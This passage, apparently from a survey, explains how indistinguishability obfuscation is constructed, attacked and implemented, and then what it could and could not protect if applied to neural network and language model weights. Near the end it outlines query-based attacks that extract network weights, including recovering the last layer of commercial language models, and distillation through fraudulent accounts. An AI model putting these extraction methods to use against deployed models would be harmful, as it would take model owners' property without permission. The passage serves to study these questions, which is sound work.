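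Limiting the length of the auxiliary input in advance might save diO. The counterexample's C\* accepts circuits only up to a fixed size, so an obfuscator designed around the limit could make its programs too large for C\* to accept. Garg and colleagues respond with a Turing machine version of C\* that accepts circuits of any size. That version requires a stronger conjecture, because the obfuscator has to protect a Turing machine.

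Despite the counterexample, diO may still hold for the specific auxiliary inputs in most applications, such as proposals for obfuscating Turing machines without first converting them to circuits. But each application would then need its own assumption, and cryptographers prefer to build many systems on a few general assumptions. Garg and colleagues saw no way to extend their argument to diO without auxiliary input, but they also knew of no applications for that version.

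## Whether indistinguishability obfuscation can be built, and at what cost

Searching through circuits in dictionary order is far too slow for any application of iO. Garg and colleagues' 2013 candidate runs in polynomial time, but they had no proof that it was secure under an established assumption. The first construction with such a proof came in 2020.

### Programs as products of matrices

The 2013 candidate rewrites a circuit as a list of pairs of 5×5 matrices. Each pair belongs to one input bit, with one matrix for 0 and one for 1. To run the program, the user picks the matrix in each pair that matches the input bit and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix if the output is 0 and another fixed matrix if it is 1. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of its input length can be rewritten this way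 as a list of polynomial length.

The AND of two bits x and y can be computed by multiplying four matrices. Let σ and τ be matrices that rearrange five objects, chosen so that the order in which they are multiplied matters. The first and third matrices are σ and σ⁻¹ if x = 1, and both are the identity if x = 0. The second and fourth are τ and τ⁻¹ if y = 1, and both are the identity if y = 0. If either bit is 0, the product is the identity, because any remaining σ or τ cancels with its inverse. If both bits are 1, the product is στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹, which differs from the identity because στ and τσ are different.

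For a larger circuit, we replace each of the four matrices with the list for a smaller circuit. Each level of gates can make the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 may need 4¹⁰ matrices, or about a million. Five objects are necessary because with fewer, repeating this replacement eventually gives only the identity.

Anyone who reads these matrices can work out the circuit, so the obfuscator disguises them. For three matrices M₁, M₂ and M₃, it picks random invertible matrices R₁ and R₂ and publishes M₁R₁, R₁⁻¹M₂R₂ and R₂⁻¹M₃ instead. The random matrices cancel when the user multiplies everything in order. But an attacker could use the matrix for x = 1 at position 1 and the one for x = 0 at position 3, and get a product that no real input gives. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues added more random factors, which cancel only if the user gives each input bit the same value at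 every position.

They then encoded every matrix entry with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them a fixed number of times, and test whether the result is zero, and it should allow nothing else. Ordinary homomorphic encryption wouldn't work because the user would get an encrypted answer they couldn't read.

Barrington's theorem covers only shallow circuits. For deeper ones, Garg and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009. The owner publishes two encryptions of the circuit under different keys. The user runs both encrypted circuits on the input and gives the two encrypted answers, with a proof that they are correct, to a small obfuscated program. This program checks the proof and decrypts one of the answers, and a shallow circuit can do both. The second encryption is needed for the security proof, which replaces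 the circuit in one encryption while the small program contains only the key to the other.

### Attacks on the multilinear maps

The zero test was the weak point. The proposed maps hide each number behind random noise. To test for zero, the user multiplies an encoding by a published value and checks whether the result is small. If the hidden number is zero, the result is too small to wrap around the modulus, so it gives an exact equation in the hidden noise. An attacker who runs the program on many inputs collects many such equations and may be able to solve them for the secrets. From 2015 onwards, cryptographers used these "zeroizing" attacks against all three main proposals for multilinear maps.

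Breaking a map does not always break the obfuscator built on it. *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation* notes that some of the attacks apply directly to the obfuscation candidate and others only to the underlying encodings. In 2016 Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked several obfuscators directly, by presenting pairs of equivalent programs whose obfuscated versions they could tell apart. Other cryptographers repaired the constructions, but the main evidence that a repaired version was secure was that nobody had broken it yet, and more attacks followed.

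### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Huijia Lin and others looked for constructions that needed fewer multiplications from the map. Lin's first version, in 2016, needed a map that could multiply up to 30 hidden numbers, and later versions needed only three. Cryptographers had relied on pairings, which are maps that can multiply two hidden numbers, since 2000.

This approach was possible because functional encryption is enough to build iO. Prabhanjan Ananth and Aayush Jain proved this in 2015, as did Nir Bitansky and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. For a circuit C with n input bits, the obfuscated program consists of one encrypted message and n + 1 keys, which the user applies in order:

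1. The message contains C and an empty string. The first key decrypts it to two new encrypted messages, one containing C and the string 0, the other containing C and the string 1.
2. The user keeps the message that matches the first input bit. If that bit is 1, the second key turns the message into encryptions of C with 10 and C with 11.
3. After n steps, the user has an encryption of C together with the whole input x, and the last key decrypts it to C(x).

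For 64-bit inputs there are 2⁶⁴ possible final messages, but the owner publishes only one message and 65 keys.

Every key except the last has to run the encryption algorithm for the next level. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, identifies this recursion as a major source of overhead. The encryption also has to be compact, so the time to encrypt a message must grow more slowly than the size of the circuit that the key will run on it. If encrypting at each level took twice as long as at the next, encrypting at the first of 64 levels would take 2⁶³ times as long as at the last.

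The security proof goes through the 2ⁿ inputs one at a time, so each input must add far less than 2⁻ⁿ to the attacker's chance of success to keep the total small. The underlying assumptions must therefore hold against attackers with more than polynomial time, which cryptographers call subexponential security.

### Jain, Lin and Sahai's four assumptions

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed a compact functional encryption scheme, and so iO, from four assumptions:

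- Learning with errors (LWE), the assumption behind compute-and-compare obfuscation. The right-hand sides of random linear equations look random if each contains a small error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field. This is a similar statement about equations modulo a large prime, but most of the equations are exactly right and the few wrong ones can be off by any amount.
- A local pseudorandom generator. Some generator stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for a constant τ > 0, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, such as five.
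- The symmetric external Diffie–Hellman assumption (SXDH). A pairing uses two groups, in which people can publish a number a in the hidden form gᵃ. Anyone can add hidden numbers within a group, or use the pairing to multiply a number from one group by a number from the other, once. The assumption is that in either group, nobody who sees the hidden forms of a and b can tell the hidden form of ab from that of a random number.

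The LPN assumption is plausible because a few wrong equations make the usual method of solving linear equations fail. Suppose there are 10,000 unknowns and one equation in 100 is wrong. The method needs 10,000 correct equations, but the chance that 10,000 equations picked at random are all correct is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

We can rewrite the evaluation of any circuit so that each output bit depends on only a few bits of the data and of a long random string. To keep the encryption short, the encryptor supplies only a seed, which the local generator expands into that string. Each output is then a polynomial that multiplies only a few secret values together, though this may still be more than the two that a pairing can multiply.

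LPN removes the extra multiplications. The encryptor publishes the seed masked by LPN right-hand sides, which depend on a much shorter secret s. Computing on the masked seed then requires multiplying entries of s. If a term contains four entries of s, the encryptor can compute all products of two entries in advance, and the pairing multiplies two of those products. If s has 100 entries and the seed has a million, there are only 5,050 such products.

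The wrong equations in LPN make some of the outputs wrong, but only a few, because the errors are rare and each output depends on only a few seed entries. The encryptor arranges the corrections in matrices that are mostly zeros and writes each matrix as a product of two thin matrices. Applying the corrections therefore also needs only products of two secret values.

In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai removed the need for LWE and replaced SXDH with the decisional linear assumption. Under this assumption, when three numbers are hidden as exponents of different bases, nobody can tell whether one is the sum of the other two. In 2025, Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the local generator with another version of LPN.

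### What "well-founded" promises

The proof shows that anyone who could tell apart the obfuscations of two equivalent programs could also break one of the assumptions. Cryptographers had already studied these assumptions for other purposes, whereas the earlier candidates relied on assumptions invented for obfuscation. Nobody has proved any of the four, and doing so would also prove that P ≠ NP. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the construction an amazing theoretical result and agreed that the assumptions "make real-world sense", but he wrote to add caveats to a magazine article he found breathless. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone can run the obfuscator in a reasonable time.

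It also gives no protection against quantum computers. Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer recover a from gᵃ, which breaks every assumption about pairings. An owner can't recall a program after handing it out, so an attacker could keep a copy until such a computer exists. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) reports that nobody knows how to build quantum-resistant iO from well-founded assumptions.

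### Lattice-based candidates

LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect it to resist quantum computers, so they have tried to build iO without pairings. Their candidates give the user LWE equations and some extra information about the errors, because the user couldn't decrypt the output without it. The security proof has to assume that this extra information doesn't help an attacker.

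Several of these assumptions have turned out to be false. In 2020 and 2021, Romain Gay and Rafael Pass, and separately Hoeteck Wee and Daniel Wichs, proposed constructions that relied on new assumptions of this type. Samuel Hopkins, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin soon found counterexamples to both. The counterexamples depended on writing the circuits in specially chosen ways, so they refuted the assumptions as stated but did not break the obfuscators. Barhoush and colleagues describe these assumptions as ad hoc and count several as broken.

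Another group of candidates relies on the evasive LWE assumption. Let B and P be public matrices and S a secret one. Someone who has SB with small errors added, and a matrix K of small numbers with BK = P, can multiply the two to get SP with small errors. The assumption is roughly that K has no other use. More precisely, if noisy SB and noisy SP together look random, then noisy SB still looks random to someone who also has K.

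Evasive LWE is a family of assumptions, one for each way of choosing the matrices and the attacker's side information. In the "private-coin" versions, the side information can depend on random choices that the attacker never sees. In 2025 Yao-Ching Hsieh, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin published zeroizing attacks on private-coin versions, and a group led by Shweta Agrawal also published attacks. Suegami describes two repairs. One rounds the values in the functional encryption scheme that the attacks exploited, and the other fixes an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance, so that nobody can choose a bad one. Hsieh, Jain and Lin also proposed basing iO on a different assumption, circular security with random opening.

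*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still relies on private-coin evasive LWE, but replaces the recursive encryption with matrix products. It encodes the input x roughly as s(A − xG) + e, where s is secret, A and G are public matrices, and e is a small error. The user must be able to get this encoding for any input, but if two inputs shared the same s, an attacker could subtract their encodings to cancel A and then solve for s.

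Each input therefore gets its own secret. The obfuscated program contains two matrices for each input bit, and the user multiplies by the one that matches the bit's value. Doing so also multiplies the secret by a hidden matrix that depends on the bit. For 64-bit inputs, 128 matrices are enough to generate 2⁶⁴ encodings with different secrets.

The proof requires another new assumption, all-product LWE, under which these encodings look random even to an attacker who has all of them. Suegami and colleagues explain why a 2019 attack on related schemes doesn't apply. Their proof directly covers only pseudorandom functions. To obfuscate another circuit C, the owner obfuscates C(x) ⊕ Hash(x), which looks random, and the user computes Hash(x) and XORs it with the result to recover C(x). This step requires treating the hash function as an idealised object that everyone can call.

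### Obfuscating quantum programs

Quantum iO would hide programs that run on quantum computers. Barhoush and colleagues published a result in August 2026 that may explain why nobody has proved such a scheme secure from standard assumptions. The result concerns falsifiable assumptions, which can be stated as a game where an efficient referee can decide whether the attacker has won. LWE is falsifiable, but evasive LWE isn't, and neither is iO itself, because the referee would have to check that two circuits compute the same function.

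Barhoush and colleagues consider obfuscators for quantum circuits that reject every input, the weakest useful case. Such an obfuscator would give witness encryption for statements with quantum proofs. Anyone with a quantum state that proves the statement could decrypt a message encrypted under it, but if the statement were false, nobody could learn anything about the message.

A security proof usually provides a reduction, an efficient algorithm that turns any attacker on the encryption into an attacker on the assumption. Barhoush and colleagues construct two attackers. One has unlimited computing power and breaks the encryption. The other is efficient and only imitates the first, but no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart by querying them. A reduction that breaks the assumption with the first attacker must therefore also break it with the second. The reduction and the second attacker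 together would then form an efficient attack on the assumption, so either the assumption is false or the reduction doesn't exist.

The argument covers only reductions that send the attacker non-quantum queries all chosen in advance, use honestly made encryptions, and keep the same security parameter. It also assumes that some statements with quantum proofs can't be verified by exchanging two non-quantum messages. The best known method without idealised functions takes four messages.

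The result therefore rules out only one kind of proof, and quantum iO may still exist. Someone could prove it secure with a different kind of reduction or from an assumption that isn't falsifiable. The result also doesn't cover obfuscators that output a quantum state instead of ordinary text.

The method cannot extend to iO for ordinary programs. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction already uses falsifiable assumptions, so a similar result for ordinary iO would mean that one of those assumptions was false. No one has constructed iO that hides ordinary programs from quantum attackers using standard assumptions, or proved that doing so is impossible.

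### What implementations have cost

In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014), Apon, Huang and colleagues obfuscated a point function with a 16-bit secret, using one of the multilinear maps that cryptographers later attacked. On a 32-core machine, obfuscation took about 7 hours and one evaluation took about 3 hours. The obfuscated program took up 31 gigabytes, whereas a table of the function's 65,536 one-bit outputs would take up 8 kilobytes. They aimed for 52 bits of security, while designers of modern ciphers aim for 128. At 52 bits, an attack should take about 2⁵² steps, or 52 days at a billion steps a second.

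Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues implemented the 2013 candidate and found it far from practical (*Idea Benchmarking Indistinguishability Obfuscation a Candidate Implementation*, 2015). Halevi, Halevi and colleagues had to leave out the random factors that stop attackers from mixing inputs (*Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, 2017). Their obfuscator is therefore limited to programs that use each input bit at only one position, because such programs don't allow mixing.

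The most recent measurements come from Machina iO, the Ethereum Foundation team that develops Diamond iO. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, published in the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, reports that obfuscating a "4-bit circuit" can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. It doesn't give the hardware or the security level. If the circuit has four input bits, anyone can reconstruct its full output table with 16 queries, so there is nothing to hide and the experiment tests only whether the construction works.

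It also tests only part of the scheme. In mid-2025 Suegami said that the team's implementation could do only linear operations on encrypted data and encrypted a key instead of the whole circuit. It also left out the hash step and contained a pseudorandom function that the team had found it could not prove secure. The parameters might be too optimistic as well. The 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO*, from the Ethereum Foundation's PSE research programme, scheduled obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter.

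Suegami and colleagues also estimate that Diamond iO makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time, and decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme takes almost all the rest, so making the step even faster would save almost no time.

Multiplying these measurements by a larger program's gate count would not give the computing resources its obfuscation would need. In the matrix method, each level of gates can quadruple the number of matrices. In lattice schemes, errors grow during the computation, so a deeper circuit may need larger numbers throughout. Theoretical results on program size are more encouraging. Abhishek Jain, Jin and colleagues point out that cryptographers can obfuscate Turing machines so that the obfuscated program's size grows with the length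 of the input but not with the running time. These results describe growth rates, so they don't determine how many gigabytes a particular program would need.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, reviewed the field in a series of posts that began in June 2026. *Obfuscation* (Buterin 2026) calls obfuscation the most powerful tool that cryptographers have conceived. But the news site Unchained reported that he also described the running time of the conservative constructions as "literally galactic", meaning longer than the lifetime of the universe. He compared the field to zk-SNARKs around 2010, years before these short proofs that a computation is correct became practical. In July, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin 2026) rated Diamond iO's running time lower, as "planetary". Buterin considered it still infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from some uses, and warned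 that Diamond iO's assumptions are much less tested.

Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, describes a third approach, local mixing, which uses neither lattices nor pairings. The obfuscator rewrites the circuit with reversible gates, adds junk gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. The security of local mixing doesn't reduce to any well-studied mathematical problem. The designers hope to make it trustworthy the way hash functions became trustworthy, through repeated attacks and repairs, and to use AI to do decades of this work in a few years. Buterin calls it "a wild and risky bet", because earlier attempts to hide keys by scrambling code have generally failed.

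## Applying the results to model weights

If iO became fast enough to run on a large neural network, a company could obfuscate a model it had trained and let customers run it on their own machines. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company would no longer have to pay for the computation behind each answer. It adds that customers would learn nothing beyond what they could learn from queries. That second claim describes virtual black-box obfuscation, but the paper's theorem about neural networks provides only iO, which is a weaker guarantee.

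The theorem states that if iO exists for Boolean circuits, then a neural network can be obfuscated by converting it into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. Most of the difficulty is in the conversions, because in the theorem, a network is a function of real numbers, while a circuit works on bits.

### From real numbers to bits and back

Suppose a network f takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs one number in the same range. The procedure keeps the first k binary digits of each input number, so the circuit has n × k input bits. Dropping the remaining digits changes each number by at most 2⁻ᵏ. The network's Lipschitz constant L limits how much this can change the output: if no input number changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most Lδ. The circuit's output is therefore within L/2ᵏ of the network's.

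Translating the gates back into neurons is easy. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If a and b are bits, then max(0, a + b − 1) is their AND, and 1 − a is the NOT of a. Reading the bits from a real number is harder. The first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump. When x is very close to 1/2, the network gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of a bit, and the gates may then produce a meaningless output.

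Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a known method to get around this. The network evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and outputs the median of the results. The shifts are spaced so that each of the input's n numbers can land too close to a jump in at most one copy. At most n copies are spoiled, so a majority are good and the median lies between two good results. For an image with 784 pixels, the network contains 1,569 copies of the circuit.

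The conversion back adds an error of at most twice the largest change in the circuit's output between neighbouring inputs. That change is at most 3L/2ᵏ, so the whole round trip changes the output by at most 7L/2ᵏ. If L is 100, then 20 bits per input number keep the error below 0.001. Deep networks can have a very large L, but each doubling of L requires only one more bit per number.

Language models avoid the rounding of inputs. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which a circuit can represent exactly.

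However, the circuits are too large for implementations of iO, which have so far handled only very small programs. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 16-bit integers takes about 1,500 gates. A model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token, so its circuit has about 10¹³ gates before obfuscation.

The guarantee is also narrow, because iO makes two networks indistinguishable only if their circuits have the same size and agree on every output bit for every input. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the mathematical function, but computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. If any output bit differs, iO guarantees nothing about the original and reordered networks. In a ReLU network, the owner can prevent this by using enough digits to make all the arithmetic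 exact, but that makes the circuit even larger.

### Which way the inclusion has to run

The owner would not have to settle for iO if neural networks were special enough for VBB obfuscation. The impossibility result for TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits, bears on this possibility because transformers, the networks behind current language models, are closely related to TC0. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate every transformer with a fixed number of layers whose numbers have at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant.

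TC0 contains unobfuscatable circuits, but this result extends to transformers only if they can compute whatever TC0 circuits can, or at least the functions in the counterexample. Showing that transformers lie in TC0 is not enough, because a class with unobfuscatable programs can contain a smaller class with none. Password checks, for example, also lie in TC0, and Wee's method hides them.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved this inclusion for transformers with pause tokens, which are blank symbols, such as "...", added to the input so that the network can do more computation. In their construction, each gate and each wire of the circuit has its own pause token. The positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, describe how the gates are connected.

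Two layers of the transformer then compute one layer of gates. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate that feeds it. In the second, each gate token averages the values on its wires, and the network compares the average with the gate's threshold. Suppose a gate outputs 1 if at least three of its five inputs are 1. The average is then at least 0.6 when the gate should output 1 and at most 0.4 when it should output 0, so the network can compare it with 0.5.

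A transformer that uses numbers of about log n bits can compute everything in TC0 if it is given polynomially many pause tokens. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill (2025) reached the same class for transformers whose attention averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results hardly depend on the type of attention or the model's width.

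We can now put the argument together from three premises.

1. If factoring Blum integers is hard, TC0 contains an unobfuscatable family. Anyone who holds a circuit equivalent to a member can recover its secret string γ, which queries alone don't reveal.
2. Every circuit in the family has an equivalent transformer with pause tokens that is at most polynomially larger. One can build this transformer efficiently by writing the circuit, with its secret keys, into the positional encodings. London and Kanade's transformers give one-bit answers, so the input must also state which output bit the user wants.
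3. Anyone who holds a transformer can efficiently convert it into an equivalent circuit. The same is true of any other program that runs in polynomial time on inputs of a fixed length.

Suppose some method could turn every transformer of this kind into a virtual black box, and we apply it to a transformer built from the unobfuscatable family. Anyone who has the obfuscated transformer can convert it into a circuit and recover γ. Someone with only query access cannot do this, so no such method exists. The theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* can supply the third premise, but the argument would also work if the circuit were deep.

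### How close this comes to real language models

One relevant difference between real transformers and the idealised ones in the premises is that most real models don't get pause tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* notes that transformers without them are hard to match to any well-known class of circuits. But we can build padding into the counterexample by lengthening the input with symbols that the function ignores, and the transformer can use their positions as workspace.

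Precision is a more serious difference. Real models store each weight in a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 8, regardless of input length. London and Kanade proved that with constant precision, transformers with pause tokens compute exactly AC0, which has no threshold gates. The counterexample isn't known to fit in AC0, so the argument's second premise isn't known to hold for a constant-precision model that answers in a single pass.

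The argument works again if the model writes intermediate text before it answers, as reasoning models do. London and Kanade cite earlier proofs that this makes transformers as powerful as general polynomial-size circuits, even with constant precision. The main impossibility theorem then applies directly, without any assumption about factoring.

All these results concern methods that would have to work for every possible setting of the weights, so they don't establish that any particular trained model can't be obfuscated. The VBB definition isn't useful for a single fixed model, because the simulator can have that model's circuit built in, and even an obfuscator that changes nothing meets the definition. Whether obfuscation is possible is only a sensible question for a collection from which the owner picks in secret, such as all the models that one company's training procedure might produce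 from different data and random choices.

Nobody has proved or refuted that virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is possible for trained language models. The counterexample to general VBB obfuscation needs a part that computes on encrypted bits and checks the result, and there is no obvious reason training would produce one. The theorems about auxiliary input don't settle the question either, because they apply to functions whose answers look random even to someone who has seen many others, while a language model is useful partly because its answers follow learnable patterns. But no VBB method works for all transformers, so an owner who wants a proof of security can't rely on one that is said to.

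### Weights, data, method and capability

The remaining option is iO. When owners talk about protecting "the model", they may mean the exact weights, the training data, the training method, or what the model can do, and the protection iO offers differs greatly among these.

Many settings of the weights give the same function. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be reordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing the output, as long as their connections move with them. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its constant term while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. If the arithmetic is exact, iO hides which of these settings the owner has. This protects very little, because any of them would work equally well for a thief.

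A thief might find an ordinary layered network more useful than a mass of logic gates, since it is much easier to train further. Kalavasis and colleagues expect obfuscation to stop people from reusing parts of a network for other tasks. This seems plausible, but the definition of iO doesn't guarantee it. If some equivalent program of the same size hides the original layers well, iO hides them too, but nobody has shown that such a program exists.

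iO hides traces of the training data that don't affect the model's outputs. Suppose the model's file contains embeddings for tokens that the model can never receive, and these embeddings carry traces of the training text. Replacing them with zeros gives an equivalent model, so iO hides the traces. But if some prompt makes the model output somebody's address, every equivalent program outputs it too, so iO cannot hide the address.

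Other attacks on privacy also work through outputs. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscation doesn't stop such attacks, and they recommend specialised defences such as differential privacy. Differentially private training adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can influence the finished weights. Its guarantee holds even if the weights are published, with or without obfuscation, so Kalavasis and colleagues are too pessimistic about it when they say that these defences fail once an attacker has the weights.

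The method includes the architecture as well as the training recipe. iO can hide the architecture if a network of a known design computes exactly the same function, as with the two sorting routines. Such an equivalent is easy to find for a sorting routine, but the owner of a trained model would have to know that some network of a standard design gives the same output, bit for bit, on every input.

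The training recipe affects the finished program only through the weights. Two recipes that led to equivalent networks would be indistinguishable after obfuscation. But different recipes usually lead to different functions, so the model's answers can contain clues to the recipe, such as phrasing it learned from another company's model.

iO can't hide the capability, because an obfuscator has to preserve it. The customer gets a program that writes the same code and answers the same questions as the original, and can copy it and pass it on. Kalavasis and colleagues compare obfuscation to the way Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source. That comparison also shows the limit, since anyone who copies the machine code has a working copy of Office.

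An owner might try to hand over only part of a capability. Barak and colleagues describe a seller who has discovered a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell a program that breaks one particular cryptosystem, without giving the buyer a general factoring program. Similarly, the owner of a language model could wrap it in a filter that blocks all questions outside one subject, then obfuscate the model and filter together. A virtual black box would prevent the buyer from using the rest of the model. iO guarantees this only if there is an equivalent program of the same size from which nobody can extract the blocked abilities, and the owner would have to show that such a program exists.

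### What queries recover

No obfuscator can hide what queries reveal, and someone who has a copy of the model can query it as often as they like without paying the owner. For small ReLU networks, queries reveal nearly everything.

Suppose a network with one input and one neuron computes f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). The output is 0 until x = 2, and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who queries points along the line can find the bend at 2 and measure the slope on either side, but can't tell this network from 6 × max(0, x − 2), because the two compute the same function. Here, queries reveal everything except which of the equivalent networks is being used, and iO would hide the same thing.

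Larger ReLU networks have many bends, one wherever a neuron switches on or off. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used these bends to work out the weights one layer at a time. They extracted a network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵. A group led by Isaac Canales-Martínez later removed a step that took exponential time, and applied the improved attack to a network with about 1.2 million parameters. In 2025 Carlini, Adi Shamir and others published a polynomial-time attack that works even if the network outputs only the predicted class. They used it on an image classifier with nearly a million parameters.

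If a network can be extracted through queries, it is close to being trivially obfuscatable, since the owner could publish what the extraction attack produces. Doing so would hide almost nothing about the original weights, but no other method could hide more, because anyone who can query the published network could run the same attack.

If standard assumptions hold, no efficient attack can copy every network from queries. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that if small ReLU networks of constant depth can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm can learn all slightly deeper ones from queries, even approximately with a small average error. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, this holds for networks of depth six. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) shows that attackers with quantum computers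 can't efficiently learn TC0 from queries if Ring-LWE, a variant of learning with errors, is hard for them.

Both proofs use networks or circuits that compute a pseudorandom function, and so does the proof that TC0 contains unobfuscatable circuits. Pseudorandom functions can therefore protect a network against queries, but they also make it possible to build a network whose secrets can be recovered by anyone who has its code. Trained networks may not contain pseudorandom functions, so neither result predicts how secure a particular model would be.

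The exact attacks rely on feeding the network very precise real numbers, but a language model accepts only tokens. It also has far more parameters. In 2024 a group led by Carlini nevertheless recovered one layer of several commercial language models. The last layer multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers by a matrix, which gives one score for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Whatever the prompt, the resulting list of scores is a combination of the same h lists. An attacker who collects more than h lists of scores can therefore work out h, and then the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

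The group spent under $20 to recover this matrix for OpenAI's small models ada and babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. The attack needed access to token scores, which OpenAI and Google later restricted. An owner who releases an obfuscated model can likewise choose beforehand to withhold the scores. Anyone can run the 2024 attack on a program that outputs them, even if it is obfuscated. If the program outputs only the chosen token, the scores are internal values that an equivalent program might not reveal.

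### Copying a capability without the weights

An attacker who wants a model's capability doesn't need to recover any of its weights. The attacker can instead use distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015 as a way to compress models. The student can differ from the teacher in architecture and size, and it doesn't have to agree with the teacher on every input.

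Distillation of language models seemed less effective at first than it does now. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but remained much worse on factual questions. Reasoning transferred better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its large reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

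DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but outsiders can also distill a model through its query interface. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges doesn't establish how much the companies' models gained from them.

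Anthropic could at least detect and close accounts, because the queries ran on its own servers. A company that gives out an obfuscated copy loses this defence. The customer can generate 16 million answers, or a billion, limited only by its computing power. If the owner's main worry is distillation, handing out an obfuscated model is therefore worse than keeping the model behind an interface.

### Marks that survive and marks that don't

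An owner who can't prevent copying may put a watermark or fingerprint in the model to help prove where a copy came from. Barak and colleagues ruled out schemes that protect every program's mark without changing its function. They then defined a much weaker requirement, which they call occasional watermarking. It requires only that each efficient method for removing marks fail noticeably often on at least one program and message, even if it succeeds on all the others.

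Barak and colleagues proved that even this is impossible if efficient iO exists, because a thief could remove the mark by running the marked program through an iO obfuscator. Suppose a program C is padded to the size of its marked version. The two programs then have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscations apart. If the owner's detector still found the mark in 1% of the obfuscated marked copies, it could distinguish them from obfuscated copies of the padded C, where it would almost never find a mark because a useful detector must not flag unmarked programs. That would contradict iO. The thief doesn't need to know where the mark is or what it looks like.

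The proof covers any fingerprint that an owner adds to a neural network's trained weights without changing any output bit. The owner might encode a customer number in the order of the neurons, in the factors that scale the weights, or in weights that the network never uses. iO would erase all of these, but a thief could already erase them today by shuffling the neurons, rescaling the weights and overwriting the unused ones.

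The proof doesn't apply to fingerprints added during training. In 2017 Yusuke Uchida and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty, so that multiplying some of the weights by a secret matrix gives the owner's message. The proof needs an unmarked network that computes the same function, and there may not be one, because the penalty also changes the function slightly. The owner would still have trouble reading the message from an obfuscated copy, which has no recognisable weights to multiply. They would first have to extract the weights through queries, which is feasible only for small networks.

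A watermark in the outputs is easier to check. In 2018 Yossi Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a set of abstract pictures. The owner can test a suspect model by running it on those pictures. Obfuscation can't remove this watermark, because the obfuscated model has to give the same outputs, including the wrong labels. Further training or distillation might remove it, since both change the function the model computes. Barak and colleagues define removal in a way that excludes such changes, but they say a realistic definition should also cover attackers who change the output on a single input.

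iO could even help the owner here. Barak and colleagues suggest changing the output at a random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change. The pseudorandom generator G from the earlier example with a hidden key gives one way to do this. The owner picks a secret string r, computes y = G(r), and adds a check to the model that outputs the owner's name if the input x satisfies G(x) = y. By the same argument that hid the key, nobody can tell the obfuscated marked model from an obfuscated unmarked one of the same size.

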